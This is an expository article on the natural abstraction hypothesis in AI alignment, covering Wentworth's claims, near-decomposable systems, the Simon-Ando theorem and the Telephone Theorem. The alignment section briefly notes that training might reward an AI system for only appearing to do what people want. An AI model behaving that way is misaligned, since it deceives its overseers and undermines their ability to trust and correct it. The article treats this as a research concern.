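# Natural abstractions and the decomposition of the world into weakly interacting subsystems

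## What the hypothesis says

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that a few summaries of a system carry most of what matters about it to anything far away, and that many kinds of mind, human and artificial, learn roughly the same summaries. An abstraction, in this literature, is a summary computed from the detailed state of a system, which keeps some of the information and drops the rest. The temperature of a room, for example, summarises the motion of its air molecules.

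John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), proposed the hypothesis. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), he divided it into three parts. "Abstractability" means that, for most physical systems, the information relevant far away can be summarized in far fewer numbers than it takes to describe the whole system. "Human-compatibility" means that people already use these summaries in everyday thought and language. "Convergence" means that a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn approximately the same summaries. Wentworth considered abstractability and human-compatibility empirical questions, and hoped that theorems would settle much of convergence.

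A gear is one of John Wentworth's standard examples. It contains an enormous number of moving atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox requires only one number, the gear's angle of rotation. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview, he counted six numbers for the position of a solid water bottle and a few more for its lid, even though the bottle contains roughly a mole of particles (about 6 × 10²³).

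### Three claims and a drive across town

Human-compatibility and convergence both concern agreement between minds, and since people are one kind of mind among many, the two can go together. Wentworth's statement leaves out a further matter, which is how a mind uses its summaries when it decides what to do. Taken broadly, then, the hypothesis contains three claims:

- The world decomposes into weakly interacting subsystems, meaning groups of variables that affect one another more strongly than they affect everything else.
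- Many kinds of mind find the same decomposition.
- A planner with a good model of the world plans along the lines of that decomposition.

A driver planning a route across a city does not model the fuel igniting in the engine thousands of times a minute.

In this case, the decomposition claim is that the engine's parts affect one another in detail but affect the journey only through a few quantities, such as the speed the car can reach and the fuel it has left. Two engines with the same values for those quantities will get the driver to work at the same time, however they differ inside. This would be true of cars and roads even if nobody ever planned a trip. The claim would be false of a car that stalled on certain hills depending on the exact wear of each gasket, because choosing a route would then require knowing about the gaskets. The interaction is weak in Wentworth's sense because little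 information passes from the engine's interior to the journey, even though the engine moves the whole car.

The usual argument for the decomposition claim infers it from human success. Someone studying a sled on a slope could consider billions of variables, including the phase of the moon, but Wentworth observed that controlling perhaps a dozen gives a consistent speed. His slides for the Topos Institute talk *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* contain the general version, which is that something like this must hold fairly often, or science would not work as it does. Thane Ruthenis, another independent alignment researcher, made a similar argument from the limits of human memory in *Research Agenda* (2025). People can hold only a few things in mind at once, and they cope by breaking a body into organs or an economy into firms and sectors, so Ruthenis inferred that the world must allow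 such divisions. That inference is reasonable, but it leaves open how much of the world divides this way, since scientists may have made most of their progress on the parts that do.

The convergence claim is that others would draw the lines where the driver does. A passenger and a navigation program should both treat the car as one thing and the road network as another. A mechanic knows far more about the engine, but that knowledge only adds detail within the same part. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), the most thorough outside review of Wentworth's work, gives the main reason to expect agreement, which is that most minds need to predict similar things. A mouse running from a cat has to track where the cat is and which way it is moving. The motion of individual hairs on the cat never affects the mouse in a way the mouse could predict, and the same would be true for an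 animal with quite different goals.

Their review also shows that "the same summaries" can mean several things. Many minds might use the same small body of information and still summarize it differently. For example, one mind could track a gear's rotation speed and its temperature, while another tracked only some weighted sum of the two. For concepts to match, the useful summaries must form a roughly discrete set, with few workable blends in between. General-purpose minds must also be able to learn one another's summaries when needed, as someone who has never seen snow learns the concept after a few sightings. In 2023 the reviewers found no theorem that implied any version of convergence.

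Wentworth's favourite everyday evidence is that infants learn what "apple" refers to from one or two examples. There are 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort million-bit images into apples and non-apples, and a learner without prior expectations would need around 2^1,000,000 labelled images to find the right one. Babies must therefore start with strong expectations about which groupings a word is likely to name. This is good evidence that humans converge on the same concepts as each other, but much weaker evidence about machines, which need not share whatever expectations evolution gave infants.

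The planning claim is that the driver chooses roads first, assumes that the engine will work, and attends to it only if a warning light comes on. A driver who knew the car and the city perfectly could instead, for example, search through sequences of pedal presses or follow a memorised habit for each destination. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth gave a reason to expect the connection. An agent can influence something distant only through whatever propagates that far, so the summaries are also its means of influence. He added that his mathematics did not yet deal explicitly with agents.

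### The basic concepts, worked through on a drawbridge

Most of the theory uses a few ideas from probability and information theory, and one example can illustrate nearly all of them. Two commuters, Ann and Bo, have to cross a drawbridge that is up on half of all mornings. Each has a 90% chance of being late when the bridge is up and a 10% chance when it is down. Nothing else connects their journeys.

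A **random variable** is a quantity with a set of possible values and a probability for each. The position of the bridge, Ann's lateness and Bo's lateness are all random variables.

Two variables are **conditionally independent** given a third if, once the third is known, learning one gives no further information about the other. Bo is late on 50% of mornings overall, but on 82% of the mornings when Ann is late, so Ann's lateness is evidence about Bo's. Their lateness is conditionally independent given the state of the bridge. For example, when the bridge is known to be up, the chance that Bo is late is 90% whether or not Ann is late.

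**Entropy** measures uncertainty in bits: H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where the sum runs over the possible values of X. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, and so do the bridge's position and Ann's lateness. The entropy of Ann's lateness falls to about 0.47 bits for someone who knows the bridge's position.

**Mutual information**, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), is how much learning Y reduces uncertainty about X on average. Knowing the state of the bridge gives 0.53 bits about whether Ann is late. Knowing whether Bo is late gives 0.32 bits about Ann, but none if the state of the bridge is already known.

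**Kullback-Leibler divergence** measures the error of an approximation. If the true probabilities are P and a model uses Q, the divergence is D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x)). Suppose a forecaster treats the two commuters as unrelated and gives each of the four combinations of late and punctual a probability of 0.25. Ann and Bo are actually both late on 41% of mornings, both punctual on 41%, and split on the remaining 18%. The divergence is 0.32 bits, which is also the mutual information between them. In general, the mutual information between two variables equals the error of the best model that treats them as separate. Two parts of the world are therefore weakly interacting if a model loses few bits by treating them as separate.

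However, pairwise measurements can miss a connection. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* (Ruthenis, 2025) gives the example of two independent random bits and a third that equals 1 when they differ. Either of the first two bits alone carries no information about the third, but together they determine it. Extra knowledge can also create a dependence. Once the third bit is known, each of the first two determines the other, so their mutual information rises from 0 to 1 bit.

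A **causal graph** is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. If a motor raises the bridge, the graph has an arrow from the motor to the bridge, and one from the bridge to each commuter.

A **Markov blanket** is a set of variables that, once known, makes the variables inside it independent of those outside. The position of the bridge is a blanket around the motor. A worn bearing in the motor may well make Ann late, but someone who can see the bridge learns nothing more about whether she will be late by inspecting the bearing.

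Wentworth also uses blankets to define "far away". In the interview he described a series of blankets nested one inside another, like spheres in space and time, so that every influence from the centre has to cross each one in turn. The definition has no unit of distance, and what counts as far away can depend on direction. If a house beams a television episode out of one antenna, the air in the beam's path carries the episode, but the air behind the house does not.

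A **latent variable** is an unobserved variable included in a model to explain the observed ones. Ann and Bo's employer, who sees only when they arrive, might suppose that there is trouble on the road on some days. Given whether there was trouble on a particular day, Ann's lateness and Bo's are independent. Natural latents, which Wentworth later developed with David Lorell, are latent variables that make the observed parts independent in this way and can also be worked out from any one of those parts.

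A **world model** is an agent's internal model for predicting its environment, including the effects of its own actions. *Critiques of World Models* (2025) defines its main purpose as simulating "all actionable possibilities of the real world" for reasoning and acting. A good world model can still leave out a lot. In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* (2023), Ruthenis imagined an AI that has learned to drive. It can ignore planes overhead, since they affect none of its decisions, but it should notice heavy clouds, because rain reduces visibility and makes the car harder to handle. This complicates convergence, since an air traffic controller's world model would need to include the planes.

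A **planner** is a process that takes a goal and a world model and returns actions expected to achieve the goal. If Ann's goal is to reach the office by nine and her model includes the bridge, her planner might return a route through a tunnel. Getting to the tunnel is then a **subgoal**, an intermediate condition that she brings about because it helps with the goal. She could use the same world model equally well to plan a trip to the beach.

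### Where the idea came from

In the early 1960s, the economist Herbert Simon described systems in which the interactions between parts are weak, but not negligible, compared with the interactions within each part. He called this property near-decomposability. In an older example from statistical physics, balls bounce around a closed box without losing energy. The number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box stay fixed, while chaos soon makes the individual positions and velocities unpredictable. The ideal gas law is based on those few fixed quantities.

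Wentworth came to the subject from biology and finance. Biologists describe the bacterium *E. coli* as gathering information and making decisions, but their equations contain nothing labelled as a goal or a belief, and he wanted a method for finding such things in the equations. He published a first series of posts on abstraction in 2020. His 2021 project aimed for an algorithm that could be applied to any environment, like a thermometer, and would return the summaries that the environment supports. Progress was slower than he had hoped, and two years later Chan, Lang and Jenner were worried that no major experiments had appeared. The field has stayed small. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in Shallow Review's survey of AI safety research, estimates the effort at between one and ten full-time researchers. Some critics reject the premise altogether, as in *Abstractions are not Natural*.

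### Why alignment researchers took it up

People care about trees, cars and other people, and hardly at all about the positions of particular atoms. The designers of an AI system meant to protect what people care about need a way to refer to those things in the system's own terms. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth explained why accurate prediction does not automatically provide one. A simulation of every molecule in a forest contains all the information about its trees, but does not identify which molecules make up a tree. Neural networks trained only to predict, however, often have a simple marker for "tree", such as the activity of a single neuron. Wentworth explained that a system with limited capacity cannot pass along every detail, so it has to work with summaries.

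If human values had a similarly simple marker, researchers could find it and make it the system's target. Wentworth gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would contain one. He gave only about a 10% chance both that this would happen and that ordinary training would then produce an aligned system, mainly because training might reward a system for appearing to do what people want. Ruthenis was more hopeful about using the same idea deliberately. In his view, tools that could read an AI's world model would be enough for alignment, even if they could read nothing else in the system. Researchers could use the concepts they found there to define a training goal, or they could keep only the world model and train a new decision-maker on top of it.

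These plans need more than shared information. Chan, Lang and Jenner pointed out that the theory does not specify how a mind encodes what it knows. Some functions for scrambling a message are easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. The scrambled message has full mutual information with the original, but no one can read it. An AI system could therefore hold every human concept in a form that no one could translate. The reviewers nonetheless agreed that the extent of convergence is a crucial factor in how hard alignment will be. They suggested that if AI systems do not come to share human concepts by default, more of the alignment effort might go into making them use those concepts.

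## Strong links within parts, weak links between them

Because the links between parts are weak in Simon's nearly decomposable systems, each part behaves over a short period almost as if the others were absent. Over a long period, each part responds to the others only through an aggregate, such as an average or a total. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) presented both propositions to a general audience. Simon and his graduate student Albert Ando had published the mathematics a year earlier.

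### Heat in a two-room building

Simon's example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms are good insulators, and the partitions that divide each room into cubicles are poor ones. If the temperatures start out uneven, the cubicles within each room will be at nearly the same temperature after several hours, but the rooms will still differ. After several days, the whole building will be at almost the same temperature.

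Suppose two rooms share a wall and each has two cubicles. Room A's cubicles start at 24 and 16 degrees, and room B's at 20 and 12. The exchange rate between the two cubicles in a room is 1 per hour, so for each degree of difference between them, the warmer one cools and the cooler one warms at 1 degree per hour. The 24-degree cubicle faces the 20-degree one through the wall, and the 16-degree cubicle faces the 12-degree one, but the exchange rate for each of these pairs is only 0.01 per hour.

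Inside room A, the warm cubicle cools while the cool one warms, so the gap between them closes at twice the exchange rate, or 2 per hour. After t hours the gap is 8e^(−2t) degrees. The wall does not affect it, because each cubicle is 4 degrees warmer than the one across the wall, so both lose heat through the wall equally fast. Room B's internal gap closes in the same way.

The room averages start at 20 and 16 degrees. Heat exchange between cubicles in the same room doesn't change that room's average, so the 4-degree gap between the averages closes only through the wall, at a rate of 0.02 per hour. After t hours, the gap between the room averages is 4e^(−0.02t) degrees. After three hours, it is still about 3.77 degrees, while the gap inside each room is about 0.02 degrees. The gap between the rooms takes about 35 hours to halve, compared with 21 minutes for the gap inside each room.

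From then on, one thermometer per room is enough to predict the temperature of every cubicle. If both of room A's cubicles had started at 20 degrees and both of room B's at 16, the readings after three hours would have been the same to within about a hundredth of a degree. Predictions ignoring heat flow through the wall would also have been accurate for those three hours, since room A's average falls by only 0.12 degrees. They would be wrong in the long run, because both rooms end up at 18 degrees.

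### Ando and Simon's theorem

Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, proved that this happens in any linear system with sufficiently weak links between its parts. Courtois (1971), in *On the Near-Complete-Decomposability of Networks of Queues*, gave a version for systems that move at random between states. The probabilities of the states at time t form a row of numbers x(t), and x(t+1) = x(t)Q, where the matrix Q contains the probability of moving from each state to each other state in one step. The matrix has the form

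Q = Q* + εC

Here Q* has a separate square block for each part and zeros everywhere else. C contains the links between the parts and the adjustments that keep the probabilities adding up to 1, and ε is a small number. The building has the same structure in continuous time. Its two blocks contain the exchanges within rooms, C contains the exchanges through the wall, and ε is 0.01.

The proof breaks the system's behaviour into patterns, each of which is multiplied by a constant factor at every step. These factors are the eigenvalues of the matrix. If the N blocks were completely separate, each would have one pattern with a factor of exactly 1, which is the block's own equilibrium and never fades. Once the weak links are added, one of these N factors remains exactly 1 and the other N − 1 fall slightly below it. The remaining factors, which were already well below 1, barely change. The state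 at time t is therefore the sum of a permanent equilibrium, N − 1 slowly fading patterns and many quickly fading ones.

In the building, the corresponding decay rates are 0 per hour for the overall average, 0.02 for the gap between rooms, 2 for the gaps inside the rooms, and 2.02 for any difference between those two internal gaps. In this example, that difference is zero from the start.

Ando and Simon proved that the fast patterns match those of the completely separate system as closely as desired if ε is small enough. They also proved that in the slow patterns, the variables within a part stay in almost the same proportions as in that part's own equilibrium. A part that keeps its internal proportions can only grow or shrink as a whole, so one number is enough to describe it.

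The system therefore goes through four stages. First the parts settle internally. For a while after that, they are settled but have hardly affected one another. Then they drift together, each keeping its internal balance, until the whole system reaches equilibrium. Courtois pointed out that the time the parts take to settle hardly depends on ε, while the time before the drift becomes noticeable grows without limit as ε shrinks. This difference in speed is called timescale separation.

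The same analysis applies at several levels. If two such buildings shared a very well insulated wall, each would settle to a single temperature before their temperatures converged, and one number per building would then be enough to describe them.

The original theorem covers only linear systems whose parts all affect one another weakly. Fisher (1963), in *Decomposability, Near Decomposability, and Balanced Price Change under Constant Returns to Scale*, obtained similar results for one kind of nonlinear system. Ando and Fisher also covered systems in which influence is strong in one direction and weak in the other, as when the weather heats a house but the house hardly affects the weather.

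A system can also have a good summary without being nearly decomposable. The gears in Wentworth's example push hard on each other, so they need a different explanation from Simon's, which covers systems where exchange between parts is slow.

### The same result for a wandering cat

A Markov chain is a random process in which the chances of what happens next depend only on the present state. Suppose a cat wanders around the same building. It moves to the other cubicle of its room at an average rate of once per hour, and through a flap to the facing cubicle in the other room once every 100 hours. The equations for the probability that the cat is in each cubicle are the same as those for heat.

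Three hours after someone last saw the cat, there is a 48.7% chance that it is in the cubicle where it was seen and a 48.4% chance that it is in the other cubicle of that room. The sighting therefore still has a 97% chance of being right about the room, but it is almost useless for choosing between the cubicles. It originally gave 1 bit of information about the room and 1 bit about the cubicle within it. About 0.81 bits of the first remain, and practically nothing of the second. The room is the slow variable, and it is nearly conserved for many hours.

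Meyer and Wessell (2010), in *Stochastic Data Clustering*, wrote this as a formula. After the parts have settled, the probabilities are approximately

x(t) ≈ (α₁c₁, α₂c₂, …, αₖcₖ)

where cᵢ is the equilibrium distribution inside part i, and αᵢ is the probability of being in that part. For a while the α's stay almost constant. Then they begin to drift, but the c's stay the same. Hartfiel (1996), in *Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem*, described the same stages through the powers of the matrix. The rows within each diagonal block first become identical, which means that the starting position within a part no longer makes a difference. Only later do the rows for different parts become identical too.

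The averages drift smoothly, but in an individual history the cat spends about 100 hours in one room and then suddenly leaves. *A combinatorial approach to nearly uncoupled Markov chains. I* describes such systems as having long, relatively constant periods interrupted by sudden, extreme changes. A summary like "which room" is therefore reliable most of the time but occasionally changes with little warning.

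Meyer and Wessell also used the theory in reverse, to find unknown parts. They ran the process, looked for states whose probabilities became nearly equal and then moved together, and used these groups to cluster data. Someone with four unlabelled thermometers in the building could use the same method to work out which cubicles share a room. This supports the idea that different observers could find the same parts, at least if they watch the same variables for long enough. However, there is no absolute cutoff for how weak the links between parts must be. Meyer and Wessell measured the share of total link strength that crosses a boundary, and considered it meaningful only when compared with the share for other ways of dividing the system or for other systems.

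### How large the errors are

The theorem guarantees that a small enough ε exists, which is of limited use to an engineer whose system has a fixed ε. Courtois needed actual figures because he was modelling shared computers, where programs queue for the processor and several levels of memory. In his 1971 report, he measured the "cohesiveness" of a part as the long-run probability that a system that has stayed in the part so far will still be there after the next step. For the cat, with one-hour steps, this is about 0.99 for each room. Courtois's sufficient condition for near-decomposability is that the smallest probability of staying in a part, over all the states, is much larger than the probability of leaving it.

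Parts need strong internal links as well as weak external ones. Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, showed that the accuracy of the approximation depends on the maximum coupling ε, on how sensitive each part's own solution is to small changes, and on how close each part is to splitting into smaller parts. To see why the last condition matters, suppose that thick partitions cut the exchange rate within each room from 1 to 0.02 per hour. The wall between the rooms insulates as well as before, but temperature differences within each room now decay at 0.04 per hour, only twice as fast as the difference between the rooms. The rooms' temperatures move toward each other before the temperature within each room has evened out, so one thermometer per room is no longer enough.

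Courtois also derived a procedure for estimates whose error is proportional to ε². In a variation on the cat example, suppose each flap works in only one direction, so that the cat always leaves room A from its first cubicle and always returns to its second, with the same arrangement in room B. Treating the rooms as separate gives a 25% chance of finding the cat in A's first cubicle in the long run. The true figure is 24.876%, because the cat sometimes leaves the room from that cubicle but never enters the room there. This error is proportional to ε. Correcting for this effect gives 24.875%, and the remaining error is proportional to ε², which makes it about two hundred times smaller in this case.

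The long-run balance between the parts is much harder to estimate than the balance within them. With two-way flaps and equal rates, the cat spends half its time in each room. If the rate from B to A is really 0.02 per hour instead of 0.01, it spends two thirds of its time in A. An error of the same size in a rate within a room, 1.01 instead of 1, would change the share of that room's time spent in one cubicle only from 50% to about 50.2%. Stewart (1990), in *On the Sensitivity of Nearly Uncoupled Markov Chains*, found that this sensitivity is general. This is a practical problem because weak links are often the hardest to measure.

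Recent work has made the guarantees more exact without removing these difficulties. *Finding the Smallest Possible Exact Aggregation of a Markov Chain* (2025) gives a counterexample showing that near-decomposability alone does not improve on a general error bound for aggregated chains, and that a better bound needs stricter conditions. *Harmonic-Mean Aggregation of Continuous-Time Markov Chains with Reachability Error Bounds* (2026), whose proofs are checked in the programming language Lean, computes two bounds for each part over time, one on the average error and one on how unevenly the error is spread over the states inside. Each kind of error adds to the other, but the unevenness usually shrinks as the system leaves the part. An analyst can use these bounds to calculate how large the error in a summary could become over a given length of time.

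### Why there should be parts at all

Simon called near-decomposable systems "vanishingly few systems out of all those that are thinkable", but he considered them common in nature. He used a story about two watchmakers to explain why they would be common.

Hora and Tempus both make watches with about 1,000 parts, and customers keep phoning them. Tempus's unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever he puts it down to answer the phone. Hora makes stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger subassembly, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. He has to complete 111 assemblies per watch, but an interruption undoes only the one he is working on.

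If the chance of an interruption is 1% for each part added, Tempus completes a watch in 44 out of a million attempts, while Hora completes about nine out of ten subassemblies. Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long per watch. In *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, Saltzer (1996) points out a mistake in the calculation. Simon compared the work lost per interruption (100 parts for Tempus and 5 for Hora), but he should have compared the work done per attempt, including successful attempts (about 100 parts for Tempus and 9.6 for Hora).

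Saltzer's correct method starts from the last part. If p is the chance of an interruption, adding that part takes 1/(1 − p) tries on average, and every try requires all the earlier parts to be in place. An assembly of k parts therefore takes ((1 − p)^(−k) − 1)/p steps on average. With p = 0.01, Hora is 1,973 times as fast. The same formula shows how much the result depends on the phone:

| Chance of interruption per part | Tempus, steps per watch | Hora, steps per watch |
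|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,316,257 | 1,174 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,720 | 1,116 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,052 | 1,111 |

If interruptions come less often than about once per 5,000 parts, Tempus is faster, because Hora has to do extra work to join his subassemblies. The argument therefore applies to systems that form under frequent disturbance, and less well to those a designer can assemble without interruption. Saltzer noted that early file systems and the early World Wide Web had little or no hierarchy. Designers may still prefer hierarchy for other reasons. Internet names, for example, are hierarchical so that each organisation can hand out names within its own domain without consulting anyone else.

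To apply the argument to biological evolution, Simon replaced the watchmaker with parts that come together by chance and disperse unless they reach a stable form. He admitted that the assumptions were unrealistic but thought they understated the advantage of hierarchy. The argument also assumes that stable intermediate forms exist at every level. Where they do not, it implies that complex systems will be slow to appear. Simon's example from history was Alexander the Great, who built his empire quickly out of existing states but struggled on the Scythian and Indian frontiers, where there were no large stable states to take over.

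Another gap between the story and the theorem is that Hora's subassemblies are stable on the bench but may still interact strongly in the finished watch. Assembly in stages explains why a system has parts within parts, but not why the links between those parts are weak, which near-decomposability also requires.

Simon also argued for weak links from the way bonds form. Atoms can form only a limited number of strong bonds, and they use these up in making molecules. A water molecule can't form any more covalent bonds, so it interacts with its neighbours through weaker forces. Covalent bonds typically have energies of 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, compared with about 10 for hydrogen bonds. Similarly, gravity dominates astronomy even though electrical forces are much stronger, because positive and negative charges mostly cancel out within small regions. People, too, can have only one conversation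 at a time and only so many close friends. This argument explains near-decomposability more convincingly than the watchmaker parable does, but it works only where strong interactions can be used up.

Simon (2002) later argued that under the usual conditions of mutation and selection, nearly decomposable organisms, whose parts are only weakly linked, gain fitness much faster than others. This would explain why all multicelled organisms seem to have this structure.

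Evolving populations do not always meet the conditions of the Simon-Ando theorem, however. In *Simon-Ando Decomposability and Fitness Landscapes*, Shpak, Stadler and colleagues examined whether populations settle quickly around local fitness peaks and move between them slowly, as the theorem requires. When mutation was the only source of variation and was rare enough, a wide range of cases met this condition, some trivially. The condition was hard to meet under genetic recombination, which mixes the genes of two parents.

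### Shared members and dense networks

Simon's hierarchy places each part inside exactly one larger part, but many social groups do not fit this pattern. In *Complex systems*, a 2011 essay on Simon's paper, the philosopher Daniel Little gave the example of a business lobby that influences both a government department and the strategy of a healthcare company but belongs wholly to neither. Little also expected cities to be less decomposable than Simon's examples, because schools, housing and crime strongly affect one another and nobody designed them as a single system.

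Even one shared member can make two parts much less separate. Suppose the building gets a small lobby that exchanges heat at 1 per hour with one cubicle in room A and with the cubicle facing it in room B. The direct links between the rooms are as weak as before, but the slowest temperature difference in the building now fades at about 0.4 per hour instead of 0.02, and the next slowest at about 1.4 instead of 2. The ratio between the two rates has fallen from 100 to less than 4, so there is hardly any period in which the rooms have settled internally but still differ in temperature. Counting the lobby as part of room A would not help, because a strong link to room B would then cross the boundary.

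Simon found a similar exception in economics. Most industries trade heavily with only a few others, but consumers buy from nearly all of them, so he had to treat consumption as a special case. *A Fuzzy Decomposition Method to Establish Functional Inequalities* (2024) relaxes the requirement that parts be separate by letting a state of a Markov chain belong to several parts to different degrees. It then uses the behaviour of the overlapping parts to bound how quickly the whole chain settles. This bound is useful even when one variable per part isn't enough to predict what the chain will do.

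A dense network may have no distinct parts. If all four cubicles exchanged heat with each other at 1 per hour, every temperature difference would fade at the same rate of 4 per hour. The building's average temperature would still be a good summary, but no smaller group's average would stay informative for longer than the temperatures of its individual cubicles. Simon thought such systems were much rarer in nature than nearly decomposable ones, although he allowed that people might just be worse at noticing them.

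## How detail is lost with distance

In a gearbox, a single angle is enough to predict what a distant gear will do, which Simon's weak links cannot explain. John Wentworth's explanation is that most influences pass through many layers before they reach anything far away, and they lose nearly all their detail on the way. He proved a version of this in *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), named after the game in which people whisper a message down a line and it comes out scrambled.

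### A message copied many times

Suppose a row of clerks passes on a message, which is a 0 or 1 written on a red or blue card. All four combinations are equally likely. Each clerk copies the message onto a new card of the same colour, but has a 10% chance of copying the digit wrongly. The correlation between the original digit and the nth copy is 0.8ⁿ, because each copy multiplies the correlation by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

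| Copies made | Chance that the digit is right | Information about the original digit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 2 | 82% | 0.32 bits |
| 5 | 66% | 0.08 bits |
| 10 | 55% | 0.008 bits |
| 20 | 51% | 0.0001 bits |

After ten copies the correlation is about 0.11, and someone reading the card can guess the original digit only slightly better than chance. The colour still provides its full bit of information, and would after a million copies. More careful clerks would only delay the loss. With a 1% error rate, about 0.013 bits of information about the digit would remain after a hundred copies.

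A predictable change does not destroy information. If every clerk deliberately swapped red and blue, a reader who knew the number of clerks could still work out the original colour. Wentworth's physical example is measuring a toaster's temperature from across the room. The air is cooler further away, but the person measuring can allow for that. They cannot allow for unpredictable effects, such as small air currents, so these destroy information.

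In his model, the messages are the nested Markov blankets that he uses to define "far away", such as successive shells of air around the toaster. A blanket has to include every route by which the information could get through. If a listener can ask the speaker to repeat something, the blanket has to include the speaker's memory, so the repetition doesn't bring back any information that was missing from the blanket.

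### The theorem and its proof

Call the source M₀ and the successive blankets M₁, M₂ and so on. They form a Markov chain, M₀ → M₁ → M₂ → …, because each blanket depends on the earlier ones only through the blanket just before it. Chan, Lang and Jenner wrote out the theorem formally in *Natural Abstractions*. For any such chain of discrete or continuous variables, there are functions f₁, f₂, … such that:

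- P(M₀|Mₙ) = P(M₀|fₙ(Mₙ)) for every n, so fₙ keeps everything that the nth blanket reveals about the source.
- fₙ(Mₙ) converges in probability as n grows, so distant blankets agree more and more closely on its value.

Wentworth calls a quantity on which successive blankets always agree a deterministic constraint. The colour of the clerks' cards is one.

The proof assumes that the mutual information with the source is finite to begin with, and has four steps.

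1. Processing a message cannot add information about where it came from, so I(M₀;Mₙ₊₁) ≤ I(M₀;Mₙ). This is the data processing inequality.
2. Mutual information cannot fall below zero, so it approaches some limit. Beyond a certain layer, all the losses still to come add up to less than any small amount ε.
3. The loss between layer n and a later layer m equals I(M₀;Mₙ|Mₘ), which is what someone who already knew the later layer would learn about the source from the earlier one. If this is nearly zero, then P(M₀|Mₙ,Mₘ) ≈ P(M₀|Mₘ).
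4. In a Markov chain, the later layer adds nothing to the earlier one, so P(M₀|Mₙ,Mₘ) = P(M₀|Mₙ). Together with step 3, this gives P(M₀|Mₙ) ≈ P(M₀|Mₘ).

The function fₙ(Mₙ) can therefore be P(M₀|Mₙ), the probabilities that someone who sees only the nth blanket should assign to the possible states of the source. For the clerks, these probabilities converge to certainty about the colour and equal probabilities for the possible digits.

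The limit allows for copying that is imperfect at every step. Wentworth imagined someone cutting two new strings to the length of an old one and throwing the old one away, then doing the same with each new string, and so on. Suppose each cut has a random error of about 1 centimetre. In a single line of copies, the errors would accumulate, and the length would typically be off by 10 centimetres after 100 copies. With doubling, the average length of the 1,024 strings in the tenth generation is typically off by just under 1 centimetre, and the typical error of the average never exceeds 1 centimetre in later generations because most of the new errors cancel out.

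The average changes by about 0.03 centimetres between the ninth and tenth generations, and by less each time after that, but it never stops changing. Chan, Lang and Jenner warned that readers often miss this point. The probability that two successive blankets match exactly can be zero at every step, even though information survives indefinitely. Wentworth suspected that constraints that hold only in the limit always depend on this kind of averaging.

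### Chaos and limited precision

The clerks lose information by making random mistakes. Classical mechanics has no such randomness, and a perfect description of a system's present state would be enough to work out its past. Detail still becomes useless to a real observer because small measurement errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system.

In an analysis of pinball for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger (2023) calculated that the uncertainty in the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. An uncertainty the size of an atom becomes as large as the disks after 12 bounces. Predicting one more bounce requires a starting measurement five times as precise.

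The baker's map, a standard mathematical model of chaos, shows where the information goes. A baker stretches a square of dough to twice its width and half its height, cuts it down the middle and puts the right half on top of the left. Two binary fractions, x across and y up, give the position of a raisin in the dough. Each round moves the first digit of x to the front of y.

Suppose the baker can measure each position to 20 binary digits, or about one part in a million. After 20 rounds, she cannot predict any digit of x. After 40 rounds, she cannot predict the first 20 digits of y either. The 40 digits she measured at the start still exist as digits 21 to 60 of y, but these are too fine for her to measure. She can still predict the amount of dough equally well, because it has not changed.

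In *Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator*, Wentworth described the same thing in a gas. Collisions mix the digits an observer has measured with digits she has not, until the only large-scale quantities she can predict are conserved ones, such as energy. Even a superintelligence would have instruments of limited precision, so he expects it to track the same quantities as a human scientist and make the same predictions. This is one of the better arguments for convergence, because it depends on the physics and hardly at all on how the observer thinks. However, it applies most clearly to isolated gases, and a tree or a window is not a conserved quantity in the same sense.

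The Telephone Theorem does not imply chaos, and it implies a loss of information only if there is some noise. Without noise, the exact state of the dough keeps all the information through every round of kneading, which the theorem allows. But if tiny disturbances scramble every digit after the 60th, the original digits are lost for good once the kneading pushes them past that point. In a real gas, chaos amplifies quantum uncertainty in the molecules' positions, and outside influences add more noise.

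Wentworth also gave a reason to expect this sensitivity to be common. A random function with a million input bits and one output bit can be made by flipping a coin to decide the output for each possible input. Someone who knows the function and all but 50 of the input bits still has 2⁵⁰ possible inputs to consider. Very nearly half of these give an output of 1, so the person has less than a millionth of a billionth of a bit of information about the output. Almost all functions with that many inputs behave this way.

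Majority voting is one of the exceptions. If the million bits are random votes, 50 unknown votes can leave the result in doubt only when the known votes are split by a margin of 50 or less, which happens about 4% of the time. Physical laws are not random functions, so the argument cannot show how much detail they erase. It does suggest that quantities that stay predictable when a few details are missing need a special explanation, such as a conservation law.

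### A test on artificial networks

Earlier in 2021, Wentworth had tried to measure directly how much information reaches distant parts of a system. An exact calculation is impractical in general because it must account for every possible state of everything in between. The problem is #P-hard, which makes it at least as hard as NP-complete problems. In *Computing Natural Abstractions*, he therefore used linear-Gaussian networks, in which each variable is a weighted sum of the variables that feed into it plus random noise that follows a bell curve. These networks need only standard matrix operations, and they approximate many systems that change smoothly.

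He generated a random network laid out on a plane, picked three separate neighbourhoods of variables and calculated the covariances between them. He then used singular value decomposition, which finds the weighted sum of variables in one neighbourhood that varies most strongly with some weighted sum in another, then the next strongest pair, and so on. Each pair's singular value measures the strength of the connection. If all the details of a neighbourhood mattered at a distance, many of these values would be substantial.

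In the example on Wentworth's slides for the Topos Institute, the first five singular values were 598,000, 121, 0.191, 0.00103 and 0.000201. The second is nearly 5,000 times smaller than the first, and the third is more than 600 times smaller than the second. Wentworth thought everything after the third was probably mostly numerical noise, so three numbers seemed to be enough to summarise the neighbourhood. Two of the three summary variables were the same for both distant neighbourhoods.

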